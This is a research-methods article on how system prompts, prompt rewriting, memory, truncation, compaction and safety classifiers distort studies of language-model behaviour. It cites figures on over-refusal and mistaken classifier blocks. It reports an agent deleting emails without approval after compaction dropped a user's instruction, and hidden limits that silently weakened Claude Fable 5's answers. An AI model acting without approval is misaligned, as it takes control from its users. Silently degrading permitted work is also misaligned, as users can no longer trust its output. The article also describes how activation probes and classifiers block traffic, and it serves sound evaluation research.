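According to xAI's statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had not asked about it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported xAI's admission that the person who edited the prompt had bypassed its review process. The company promised stricter reviews, round-the-clock monitoring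 and public system prompts.

The second failure began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when xAI updated software that feeds into Grok. The update unexpectedly added outdated instructions, according to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). They stayed live for 16 hours, during which Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. The instructions encouraged Grok to match the tone of the posts it answered, reply like a human and not worry about offending "politically correct" people. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports xAI's explanation that these lines led Grok to ignore its core values to be engaging. xAI said the fault lay in the system prompt and not in the underlying model, as The Decoder reported.

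The timing supports xAI's account in both cases, but the evidence comes from the company itself, and nobody tested Grok on the same posts with and without the added lines. The cause is also less clear in the July case. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that xAI had already changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed. None of the instructions xAI named mentions Jews or Hitler, so that content must have come from the weights, the posts Grok was answering or other material it had retrieved. Another model given the same instructions might have been no worse than rude. To separate the effect of the instructions from that of the model, a researcher would have to give the same instructions to several models.

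A third Grok problem that July may have come from the model rather than the prompt. Grok 4 often looked up Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions, although its official instructions did not tell it to. xAI edited the prompt but also said it was working on a fix to the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). A new prompt can suppress a behavior that began in training, so stopping a behavior by changing the prompt does not prove that the old prompt caused it.

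### Asking a model about itself

System prompts are a particular problem for studies of self-report, because a model may simply repeat information about itself from its instructions. In Claude's app, for example, the system prompt for Claude Opus 4 included the model's name, version and maker, so a correct answer to "What model are you?" would show only that the model could use its instructions. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison asked Opus 4 the same question through the API. It replied that it was Claude, made by Anthropic, but did not name a version. Most likely, the model had learned its name and maker in training and needed the app's prompt to give its version reliably, though a single reply can't rule out that it would sometimes get the version right without that prompt.

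Questions about consciousness are harder to settle this way. Scientific American reported that Claude 4, unlike most chatbots, did not deny being conscious but called itself "genuinely uncertain" and mentioned something that "feels meaningful to me". In its app prompt for Opus 4, Anthropic had told the model to treat its own consciousness as an open question and not to claim definitively that it had or lacked experiences. If the reply came from the app, the uncertainty could have come from that instruction. In the prompt for Opus 4.1, Anthropic also told the model to avoid first-person words such as "feeling" and to discuss its observable behavior instead. A model that followed this instruction would not have said "feels meaningful to me". Anthropic left both instructions out of its prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and the November 2026 prompt for Opus 5 does not mention consciousness.

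Even if the same snapshot still expressed uncertainty without the instruction, that uncertainty might not come from the model's insight into itself. *Background to Claude's uncertainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two other possible sources. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution that discusses its nature, and later models have probably learned from text that earlier Claude models wrote while following the old prompts. The post's author wrote partly from memory and did not know how much each source matters, but either would still affect the model after the system prompt was removed.

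Šekrst traced such influences directly in Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open models whose developers have released training data and intermediate checkpoints. The stock phrases chatbots use to deny being conscious were almost absent from the huge collections of text used in early training, but common in the much smaller set of example conversations that developers had selected to teach the models to chat. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained claim to be conscious. Outsiders usually can't check where such a phrase came from in a commercial model.

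Asking a model to reveal its own instructions is no more dependable. Neumann and colleagues note that Microsoft's Azure service suggests developers use the system prompt to tell the model to keep its rules confidential.

### What companies disclose

No major consumer app lets outsiders verify its entire system prompt. xAI comes closest to full publication, having posted Grok's prompts on GitHub since May 2025. But in July 2025, outdated instructions reached Grok through other software, so Grok may also receive instructions that are not in the published files.

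Anthropic publishes part of the system prompts it uses. It began in August 2024 with the prompts for three Claude models (Willison, 2024, *Anthropic Release Notes*) and now keeps dated versions for each model. The published prompts for current models cover only some chats with web search turned off. Willison found that Fable 5.1 could describe rules for ending a chat that are not in its published prompt, and that Anthropic does not publish the prompts for its agents Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

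In May 2025, xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies with public system prompts, according to Techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. Patsakis and colleagues gathered 407 prompts from 62 companies, but only 31 were official texts, all from Anthropic. The rest were unofficial copies that might be incomplete, altered or out of date.

Circulated copies of system prompts can be an unreliable record of how the prompts change. In Anthropic's official prompts for its Sonnet models, each new version added and removed a total of about 1,300 words. In one circulated series of Claude prompts, the total was about 15,000. Some of that difference may reflect real changes to unpublished sections, but some probably arose because people saved different parts of the prompt at different times. Adding a circulated prompt to an API request therefore doesn't necessarily recreate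 the app. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it sometimes moved results further from the app's.

### Does an empty prompt show the real model?

Many researchers try to avoid these problems by using a minimal system prompt or none at all. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) tested how models advise people who seek help. It kept the instructions very simple and content filtering to a minimum, to attribute the results to the models rather than to a company's product layers. The paper warns that commercial assistants built on the same models might behave differently.

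Other researchers can repeat this approach. It treats every company's model alike, and it can show that a behavior doesn't depend on the app's instructions.

But a request with no system prompt is still one particular test condition. The chat template remains, and Šekrst's results suggest it can have a strong influence. The company may also add instructions. Neumann and colleagues could write the developer's prompt through the APIs, but could not see any instructions the companies had placed above it. Even a "neutral" baseline usually contains some text. Neumann and colleagues used "You are a helpful assistant", which is itself an instruction about how to behave.

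Claude's apps always give the model a system prompt, and developers who build products on an API often write one too. The model without a system prompt is therefore a useful comparison, but it is no more the real model than the prompted one. A tendency that persists under many different prompts is better evidence about the weights. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), personas in the system prompt substantially changed the models' political positions but had less effect on how the models responded to users' identities and opinions. A researcher therefore has better grounds for treating those models' susceptibility to users as a property of the weights than for treating their political positions as one.

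In safety research, the choice of system prompt can determine which product the results describe. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the models had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had largely fixed this. Those updates do not apply to the API. Researchers testing with an empty prompt could find the weakness and warn developers about it, but their results could misrepresent the replies people receive in Claude's app.

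## Text rewritten, inserted or removed during a conversation

During a chat, software can rewrite a message, insert text that the user did not type, remove older text, or replace it with a summary (a step developers call compaction). Many of these changes are not shown in the chat window, so a researcher who has the saved transcript and the app's whole system prompt may still not know exactly what the model received.

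| Operation | What goes in | What the model receives | What the researcher usually sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | A short prompt | A longer prompt by another model | The result, and sometimes the new prompt |
| Insertion | A message | The message plus reminders, memories, files or search results | The message as typed, and some of the sources |
| Removal | A long conversation | The later part, sometimes with placeholders | The whole conversation |
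| Compaction | A long conversation | A summary, sometimes with recent messages | The whole conversation, and sometimes the summary |

### Prompts that another model rewrites

When OpenAI released the image model DALL-E 3 in 2023, it used a language model to expand each prompt, partly to add detail and partly for safety, before passing it to the image model. "A photo of a doctor" could become a paragraph about the doctor's age, clothes and surroundings. OpenAI's API returned the new text in a field called `revised_prompt`, but developers could not switch the rewriting off. They could only instruct the language model to leave their prompt unchanged.

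The probability of a particular image therefore depends on both models:

p(image | prompt) = Σ p(image | r) × p(r | prompt)

The sum runs over every rewritten prompt r that the language model might produce. Suppose the image model draws a man 90 percent of the time when it receives "a photo of a doctor", but always follows a stated gender. If the language model adds "female" to half the prompts and "male" to the other half, half the images will show women. A researcher who looked only at the images would wrongly conclude that the image model has no gender bias here. If the language model always added "male", the researcher would blame the image model for the language model's bias. Reading the revised prompts would prevent both mistakes.

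A well-known case from Google is harder to attribute to either the model or the product. In February 2024, the Gemini app produced racially diverse images of German soldiers from the Second World War, and Google paused the app's generation of images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, said the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He described the app as separate from Google's underlying models and named Imagen 2 as the model behind its images. He did not say whether the tuning changed the prompts, the weights or both, so the episode is good evidence about the Gemini app but weak evidence about Imagen 2.

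Later image tools continued to rewrite prompts. According to OpenAI's documentation from 2025, the language model that calls the company's image tool revises the prompt and returns the revised version. Google's cloud service for Imagen also rewrote prompts by default, but developers could turn this off. A researcher can use that setting to test the effect of rewriting directly, by sending the same prompts with and without it and comparing the images.

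Search tools rewrite questions too. Google's AI Mode splits a question into subtopics and runs several searches at once, which Google calls "query fan-out". The model then reads results for queries the user never typed. Rewritten queries could help explain why the app and the API often cited different pages in the health study by Pu and colleagues. But a researcher can't tell from the citations alone whether the searches differed or the model chose different pages from similar results. To find out, the researcher needs the queries, which some APIs return.

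### Reminders in long chats

Some inserted text reaches the model inside the user's message. In its 2025 system prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic said it might add reminders to the end of the user's message, inside `long_conversation_reminder` tags, because Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations. The user does not see these reminders. In its November 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic listed six kinds of reminder or warning, including ones about ethics, cybersecurity and intellectual property. Not all of them depend on a classifier, and the prompt does not specify how long a conversation must be before the long-conversation reminder appears.

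Reminders inserted into long chats make it harder to study how a model's behavior changes over a conversation, because they arrive at the stage researchers care about. Suppose Claude praises a user's ideas for 40 exchanges and then becomes more critical. The user's arguments may have caused the change, or the model may have received a reminder with an instruction to stop praising. Users have posted apparent copies of the 2025 reminder that include such an instruction, though Anthropic's published prompts do not include the wording. A reminder can also make an app's behavior look more consistent than the same model's would be without one.

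Developers can add similar instructions through the API by placing a system message partway through a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages*, this message counts as a system instruction instead of ordinary user text. Anthropic also offers a setting that shows the message to the model for the current turn only. On later turns, the message remains in the saved history but doesn't reach the model, so a log can include text the model didn't receive on a given turn, as well as omit text it did.

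### Memory and real users' sessions

ChatGPT uses its memory of earlier chats to build a changing profile of each user, according to *PromptPET* (2026), a paper on privacy. In August 2026, people with individual Claude accounts (Free, Pro or Max) had memory switched on unless they turned it off, while Team and Enterprise organizations had to turn it on themselves, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Two researchers who keep the default settings could therefore run different experiments if one uses a personal account and the other uses an employer's.

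Coding agents, which use tools to work through a task in many steps, can also carry material over between sessions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads its notes from earlier sessions, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, along with details of the computer it runs on. If a researcher repeats a task ten times in the same folder, the tenth run may start with notes from the first nine.

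Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, examined how much real users' sessions differ from bare API calls. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, who pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and copied the replies into a survey. The researchers also sent the prompts to the models the participants had used, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, as stateless API calls, which carry nothing over from earlier requests.

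Nine of the prompts each asked for five recommendations, on subjects such as films, restaurants and companies. The API recommended Tesla 93 percent of the time and Patagonia 91 percent, compared with 35 and 37 percent in users' own sessions. Recommendations in users' sessions were more varied than the API's on all nine prompts and all three measures of variety.

The other four prompts came from benchmarks. On one four-option medical question, users' sessions produced all four answers, while the API had produced fewer. The team picked questions on which the API's own answers varied, so this result does not show how often personalization changes a factual answer.

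The whole gap can't be attributed to memory, because the users' sessions also included the apps' system prompts and whatever settings each person had chosen. The study didn't include a comparison in which the same people repeated the prompts with memory off, which would have separated the effect of memory from the rest.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo got cleaner evidence about inserted text by simulating users with only the API, adding either someone's past conversations or a short user profile before each question. They ran ten simulated users of each type through 514 MMLU questions. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, every simulated user scored lower than every plain API run. For GPT-4o mini, on 23 percent of the questions, adding past conversations produced at least one answer that had not appeared in ten plain runs. Adding a profile did so on 13 percent. However, recommendations tended to vary even more with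 the profiles than in real users' sessions, so a simulation can also exaggerate personalization.

Researchers who want to exclude memory can often use a temporary chat, as Pu and colleagues did in ChatGPT. Pu and colleagues could not do this in ChatGPT Health, a mode that can draw on a user's medical records, so they deleted each conversation after collecting the reply. With no records connected, the mode's replies had almost the same medical content as standard ChatGPT's. This is little evidence of how the mode would reply to a patient whose records do enter the prompt.

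### Text that drops out

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. When a conversation grows too long for it, the simplest remedy is truncation, which drops the oldest text. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a small coding agent whose software groups each reply with its tool calls and their results, then removes the oldest whole groups until the rest fits. The software always keeps the system messages and the latest group.

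Under rules like this, an instruction in the system prompt is kept, while one in an early user message may be removed. Researchers who work through an app usually can't write its system prompt, so their instructions are often in user messages that may be removed.

Other software removes only certain kinds of text. With Anthropic's *Context editing*, the server clears the oldest tool results first and leaves a placeholder for each. Developers can also have it clear the tool calls or the model's earlier reasoning. The researcher's log may still hold a full web page that the model can no longer read. Bugs can also remove text, and one removed Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn.

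Text can also disappear before it reaches the company's server. Many programs use translators, software that converts requests from one company's API format into another's. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) built a checker to find what translators lose, described in *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs*. Of 685 completed translations, 127 (18.5 percent) passed the target format's basic checks but had silently changed instructions, roles or tool information in ways the translator could have avoided. The team wrote the test requests itself, so this rate is not an estimate for everyday traffic.

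In one of their tests, an agent had been using a tool to run commands when a system message partway through the conversation disabled the tool and told the agent to refuse further use. Two of the six translator setups kept the message intact, and two rejected the request with an error. The other two gave no warning: one deleted the message, and one turned it into a user message. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite refused to use the tool in 11 of 11 trials when the message was intact, but never refused when it was deleted. A researcher comparing how well different companies' models obey instructions could therefore mistake differences between translators for differences between models.

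### Replacing a conversation with a summary

Compaction replaces earlier conversation with a summary, which keeps some of what truncation would lose. In most agent software, the model writes the summary and then continues from it in a fresh context. Compaction usually starts when the conversation fills 90 to 95 percent of the context window, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026).

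Companies also offer compaction on their own servers. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a version that developers can switch on, in which Claude writes a summary once the input passes 150,000 tokens, or another threshold of at least 50,000. By default, Claude is instructed to include anything that would help continue the task, such as its state and the next steps. The API then drops everything before the summary. In late 2026, Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommended a newer version that lets the developer's program decide when to request a summary and keep recent turns word for word.

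In OpenAI's API, the developer also sets a token threshold, but the summary comes back as an encrypted item that OpenAI's *Compaction* describes as opaque and not meant for people to interpret. A researcher using Anthropic's threshold version can read the summary to check whether an instruction survived, while one using OpenAI's can only infer this from later behavior.

Research software can compact conversations too. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's program for testing models, has an option that summarizes the conversation when it reaches a set share of the context window, 90 percent by default, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. By default, the model under test writes the summary, so a model that summarizes poorly may appear to be bad at the task itself.

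In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest measurement of behavior before and after compaction. They asked an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and a scripted user message told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions. The agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without approval in 30 of them afterwards.

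The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Deletions followed in two of those 25 sessions (8 percent) and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was lost (37 percent). The scripted message may have contributed, since a request to continue could sound like permission. But when the researchers restated the instruction in that message, keeping the summary and mailbox the same, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The missing instruction therefore explains more than half of the violations. Some of the rest may come from how the summary described the task. In one session, it turned a request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional email and spam.

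In a larger test, Wang, Zhang and colleagues inserted 15 different user instructions into long conversations and checked which ones remained after compaction. The compaction methods kept 17 percent on average. Keeping only the five most recent turns preserved essentially none, because the instruction was in the first turn. GPT-5.4 mini kept the most, but its results ranged from 98 percent to 6.7 percent depending on the type of conversation. Instructions were kept more often when they were near the end or when the conversation was shorter.

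The chat examples were artificial. They joined about 128 separate conversations on average, which probably made one early instruction harder to recognize as important. But the team also tested 126 instructions that were already in real coding tasks, and no method kept more than 28.6 percent of those.

Whether an instruction survives in the summary and whether the model still follows it are separate matters. The team measured the second with what it calls effective retention:

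ER = (c(compacted) − c(none)) / (c(restated) − c(none))

Each c is the share of test questions on which the model acts as instructed. The model gets the compacted conversation in the first case, the full conversation without the instruction in the second, and a compacted conversation with the instruction added at the end in the third. Suppose the model complies 50 percent of the time without the instruction, 95 percent when it is restated and 59 percent after compaction. ER is then 9/45, or 0.2, so a fifth of the instruction's effect survived. Looking only at the 59 percent would make the loss seem much smaller.

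Compaction can improve results. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that analyze data, it raised GPT-5.4's score on one set of tasks by 6.4 points. But in a group of weaker agents that tended to stop early, the share of long, repetitive runs rose from 11 to 23 percent. The ranking of two models can therefore depend on whether compaction is on. Switching it off can also affect results, because long conversations can overflow the context window, and Anthropic warns that response quality degrades as conversations grow.

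### When a lost instruction looks like drift

Researchers often study whether a model keeps up an assigned persona over a long conversation. Persona drift is a gradual departure from that persona. If the software removes the instruction that assigned the persona, the result can look like persona drift.

Consider a study of 100 turns in an app that truncates its input. All the numbers here are invented. The model's window holds 32,000 tokens, of which the app's system prompt takes 2,000 and the app reserves 1,000 for the next reply. The researcher's first message contains a persona instruction of 300 tokens. Every turn then adds a message of 100 tokens and a reply of 400. The last turn at which everything still fits is

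n = 1 + ⌊(W − S − P − R − u) / (u + r)⌋

where W is the window, S the system prompt, P the persona instruction, R the reserved space, u the user's message and r the reply. The brackets mean rounding down. With these numbers, n = 1 + ⌊28,600 / 500⌋ = 58. At turn 59, the software drops the oldest turn and the persona instruction goes with it. The model answers the last 42 turns without ever receiving the instruction that the researcher is scoring it on.

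Suppose the model doesn't drift, and stays in character in 95 percent of replies while it has the instruction and 40 percent afterwards. The first 50 turns would average 95 percent and the last 50 about 49 percent, so the researcher would report a dramatic decline.

The decline might even look gradual when averaged over many conversations, because the instruction disappears suddenly but at different turns. It is gone by turn 42 if replies average 600 tokens, but lasts until turn 72 if they average 300. A larger window would prevent the problem, since the whole conversation is only about 50,000 tokens. But if every turn also added 2,000 tokens of search results, the conversation would pass Anthropic's default compaction threshold at about turn 60.

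*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates a personal assistant called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. After a series of automatic check-ins, the assistant began to refer to Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repeated check-ins had weakened the persona, but the failure did not recur in 46 attempts to reproduce it with the persona in every request, including a replay of the original conversation.

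The software caused the failures by including the persona in the system prompt when a session started but leaving it out when the session resumed. In a log of outgoing requests, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while the conversation history stayed intact. When the software sent the persona only once, 37 of 40 sessions failed in some way, compared with none of 20 when it sent the persona every time. Restoring the missing text in the next request brought back the Paul persona in all ten sessions tested.

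Deleting the instruction did not always end the persona. After a rich conversation between a person and Paul, none of 20 sessions lost it on the next turn, presumably because the model followed the example of its earlier replies. A user's correction got 18 agents talking normally again, but only one of them identified as Paul when asked who was speaking, compared with all 17 in the group that had kept the persona. These results come from one model and one agent, but they show that deleting an instruction can change behavior some time later, or in ways that ordinary conversation does not reveal.

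Models can also drift from an instruction that is still in the context window. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues, who found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation, long before most windows would fill. One proposed explanation is that the system prompt has less influence as the text after it grows.

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most extensive evidence on drift and compaction, drawn from 57 long sessions with coding agents. The researchers copied each conversation at several points, asked the copy a question such as "What's your favorite programming language?" and then discarded the copy, so their questions never affected the original. To control for the effect of length alone, they asked the same questions after filler text of the same length. Replies were scored from 0 to 3 for how much they sounded like a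 standard assistant. On one session tested with 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real conversation than after the filler. The shift usually appeared early and did not build up steadily.

Across 169 compactions, the score gap changed by an average of 0.03 points, which the team had decided in advance to treat as no meaningful change. The size of the drift is much less certain, because the average gap across all 57 sessions was positive with some of the five judge models and not with others.

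This is consistent with the email experiment. Ding and colleagues measured a general manner that the model had learned in training, which remains even if a summary doesn't mention it. A user's instruction exists only in the text, so it is lost if the summary omits it. Compaction is therefore a larger threat to studies of assigned personas than to studies of a model's default persona.

Several tests can help to separate drift from deletion.

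| Test | Expected with drift | Expected with deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Find the turn at which behavior changes | Possibly well before the calculated turn | At the calculated turn or later |
| Replay the conversation with a larger window | The change remains | The change disappears |
| Restate the instruction early and late | It may help at both points | It helps mainly after the calculated turn |

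Restating the persona instruction only at the end does little to show whether the model drifted or the instruction was deleted, because a reminder can correct either problem. The replay is more informative, and through an API the researcher can send the same history with and without the instruction. Suppose the model stays in character in 95 percent of replies at turn 10. At turn 70, it does so in 85 percent with the full history and 40 percent without the instruction. Drift then accounts for 10 points of the 55-point decline, and deletion for the other 45.

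The same approach works for summaries. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) gave agents at the same decision point four different histories and sampled 24 possible next actions with each: the full history, an older summary followed by the newer messages word for word, an updated summary that covered those messages, and the older summary without the newer messages. The researchers never carried out the sampled actions, so one sample could not affect the next.

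In an app, researchers usually can't choose which history the model receives. To check whether it still receives the opening message, they can put a random word in that message and ask for it after the last scored turn. If the model can't produce the word, it probably no longer receives the message. A correct answer is weaker evidence, because a summary or a memory feature could have kept the word without the instruction in the original message.

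## Safety classifiers that block or weaken replies

A safety classifier can stop a model from answering or cut off its reply partway through. In a transcript, either can look as if the model declined to answer. Researchers who count these cases as model refusals will attribute the classifier's effects to the model.

### From score to block

A classifier scores how likely a piece of text is to fall into a forbidden category, and the software acts if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

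Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a two-stage system for cybersecurity. A simple detector called a probe screens all traffic by examining the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe sends suspicious traffic to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block it.

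A hypothetical example shows why a second stage helps. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and the probe flags 95 of them along with 999 harmless requests, or 1 percent of the harmless total. If the software blocked everything the probe flagged, 91 percent of the blocks would be mistakes. If a second stage confirms 95 percent of the flagged harmful requests and clears 90 percent of the flagged harmless ones, about 90 harmful and 100 harmless requests remain blocked. That is about one in a thousand harmless requests, but these mistakes still make up more than half of all blocks.

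In Claude's apps, safety classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. Text the researcher never typed can therefore trigger a block. Anthropic is also making the checks depend on how much it trusts an account, so the same prompt might pass from one account and fail from another.

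### Telling a refusal from a block

An API can reveal which of these events occurred. Anthropic's API has a field called `stop_reason`, which records why a reply ended.

| Event | What a reader sees | What Anthropic's API returns |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines | A refusal in prose | Ordinary text |
| A classifier blocks the request | No reply | `stop_reason: "refusal"` and no text |
| A classifier cuts off the reply | A reply that breaks off | `stop_reason: "refusal"` after partial text |
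| Hidden software weakens the reply | A complete but worse answer | Ordinary text |

When a classifier blocks a request, the API usually also names a category, though this can be empty. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories: `cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm` (help with building competing AI models), `reasoning_extraction` (requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning) and `general_harms`. If the researcher has turned on fallback, another model may answer the blocked request, and the `stop_reason` will then look normal.

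Researchers can easily trigger the reasoning category by accident. Many prompts ask a model to fill in a scratchpad or a "reasoning" field before it answers, and Anthropic lists both as common causes of this block. Researchers who compare prompts with and without such a field could mistake the classifier's blocks for refusals by the model.

Blocks are also easy to miss in the data. The API returns a block as a successful response, not an error, and in a batch job it labels the blocked item "succeeded". A script that saves only the text will store an empty string, which an automatic grader may mark as a wrong answer.

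Anthropic's documents differ on how the model's own refusals are returned. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, published in June, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) wrote that these refusals return `stop_reason: "refusal"`, as classifier blocks do. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, which covers newer models, they arrive as ordinary text. If the June guide was right, a refusal from that summer with no category could have come from either the model or a classifier. Researchers should save the whole response, not only the text.

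OpenAI's API reports cybersecurity blocks as errors with the code `cyber_policy`. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that these safeguards cover models the company rates High or Critical for cybersecurity risk. If suspicious traffic passes a threshold, OpenAI can temporarily revoke access to the model, sometimes for a whole organization. For organizations whose data it does not retain, it can also reject individual requests, even partway through a reply. Both cases produce the same code, so an error may result from earlier prompts rather than the current one.

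Earlier prompts can affect unrelated requests too. After many risky-looking cybersecurity or biology requests, OpenAI may run extra checks on everything an account sends to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. These checks can delay a reply or replace it with the notice "This content can't be shown". If a researcher asks 500 questions about malware and then 500 about cooking, the checks could slow the replies about cooking.

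### What a block does to a refusal rate

Suppose a researcher sends 1,000 prompts to an endpoint. The weights would refuse 4 percent of them, and a classifier independently blocks 10 percent. The share that gets no answer is

1 − (1 − 0.04) × (1 − 0.10) = 1 − 0.96 × 0.90 = 0.136

or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocks 100 prompts, and the model refuses 36 of the other 900. About three-quarters of the apparent refusals therefore have nothing to do with the model's disposition. A rival model that refuses 8 percent and has no classifier would look more willing to answer, although its weights refuse twice as often.

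Leaving out the blocked prompts gives the right answer here (36 out of 900 is 4 percent) only because the example assumes that the classifier's blocks are independent of the model's refusals. In practice, the classifier and the model probably react to many of the same prompts. If the classifier had blocked all 40 prompts that the model would have refused, the model would refuse none of the remaining 900 and would seem never to refuse.

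Without the assumption of independence, the model's own refusal rate could be anywhere from 3.6 percent, if it would have answered every blocked prompt, to 13.6 percent, if it would have refused them all.

### How often deployed classifiers act

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the classifiers acted in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. The rate was much higher in tests on technical or sensitive subjects. The Agents' Last Exam figure below comes from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, and the other three come from the system card.

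| Test of Fable 5 | How often the safeguards acted |
|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (coding tasks) | 20.9% of trials |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks in many fields) | About 35% of tasks |
| Conversations designed to elicit misuse | More than half |
| ExploitBench (attacks on software) | 407 of 410 attempts |

A task's length, as well as its subject, can make a block more likely. If each step of a task had a 1 percent chance of triggering a classifier, independently of the others, a 50-step task would have a 39 percent chance of triggering it at least once. The average block rate in ordinary sessions is therefore a poor estimate of how often a classifier will block a long benchmark task.

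These figures include every block, mistaken or not. Anthropic also measured over-refusal using sensitive but acceptable prompts in seven languages. Fable 5 refused 0.01 percent of them through the API without a system prompt and 0.49 percent in Claude's app. But Anthropic ran this test with model switching on, so another model could have answered a prompt that a classifier wrongly blocked. The low figures are therefore weak evidence about how often the classifiers make mistakes.

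Anthropic's billing rules are a rough guide to which of its safety classifiers more often block requests by mistake. As of September 2026, Anthropic charged for requests blocked before any output in the biology, frontier-model and reasoning categories, where it measured few false positives. It did not charge for such blocks in the cybersecurity and general categories, which suggests that false positives were more common there.

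Companies also change their classifiers after a model's release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August 2026 update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's own testing. A researcher who tested Fable 5 on biology in July and again in September could have found a large change in its answers even if the weights had stayed the same.

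Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights but have different safeguards, so comparing them is an unusually clean test of how much classifiers matter. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, Fable 5 scored 80 percent and Mythos 5 scored 80.3. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent and Mythos 5 scored 88, a gap that Anthropic attributes to the safeguards. A researcher with access only to Fable 5 would have underestimated the underlying model's performance on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by nearly four points.

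In safety tests, by contrast, classifiers can make a model look more cautious than it is. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5 percent of a set of short cyberattack tasks, compared with 57 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 under its default safeguards. Yet without safeguards, the underlying model of Fable 5 is better at such tasks than Opus 4.8. The low figure is good evidence about the public product, but it does not show that the underlying model is cautious.

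### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its launch announcement said classifiers would pass requests on three subjects to Opus 4.8 and notify the user: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing model). Only the 319-page system card described a fourth set of safeguards, which limited Fable 5's usefulness for developing frontier language models. Users could not see when these safeguards were active.

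Anthropic has since rewritten that passage of the system card, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserved the original. It gave building pretraining pipelines (software for the first and largest stage of training), distributed training systems and the design of AI chips as examples of the restricted work. Anthropic planned to limit Fable 5's effectiveness through methods such as these:

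- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives.
- **Steering vectors** are lists of numbers that software adds to the model's activations to push its output in a chosen direction.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small number of added or existing weights and leaves the rest alone.

If Anthropic used the last method, some researchers were testing different weights from the ones they thought they were testing.

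Press accounts differ on what Anthropic hid. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model. The original system card contradicts this, stating that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model for frontier development and that the safeguards for the other three subjects would be visible. The revised card describes the first version as a "runtime modification" of the model's capabilities.

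Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. The effect on a few users could still be large. If all the affected requests came from organizations that together sent 0.1 percent of traffic, the limits would have affected 30 percent of those organizations' requests.

The policy drew criticism within hours, Goldman (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Critics argued that a tool should either do what a user asks or make clear that it won't. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access for research "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Willison objected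 to a model that "silently corrupts its replies".

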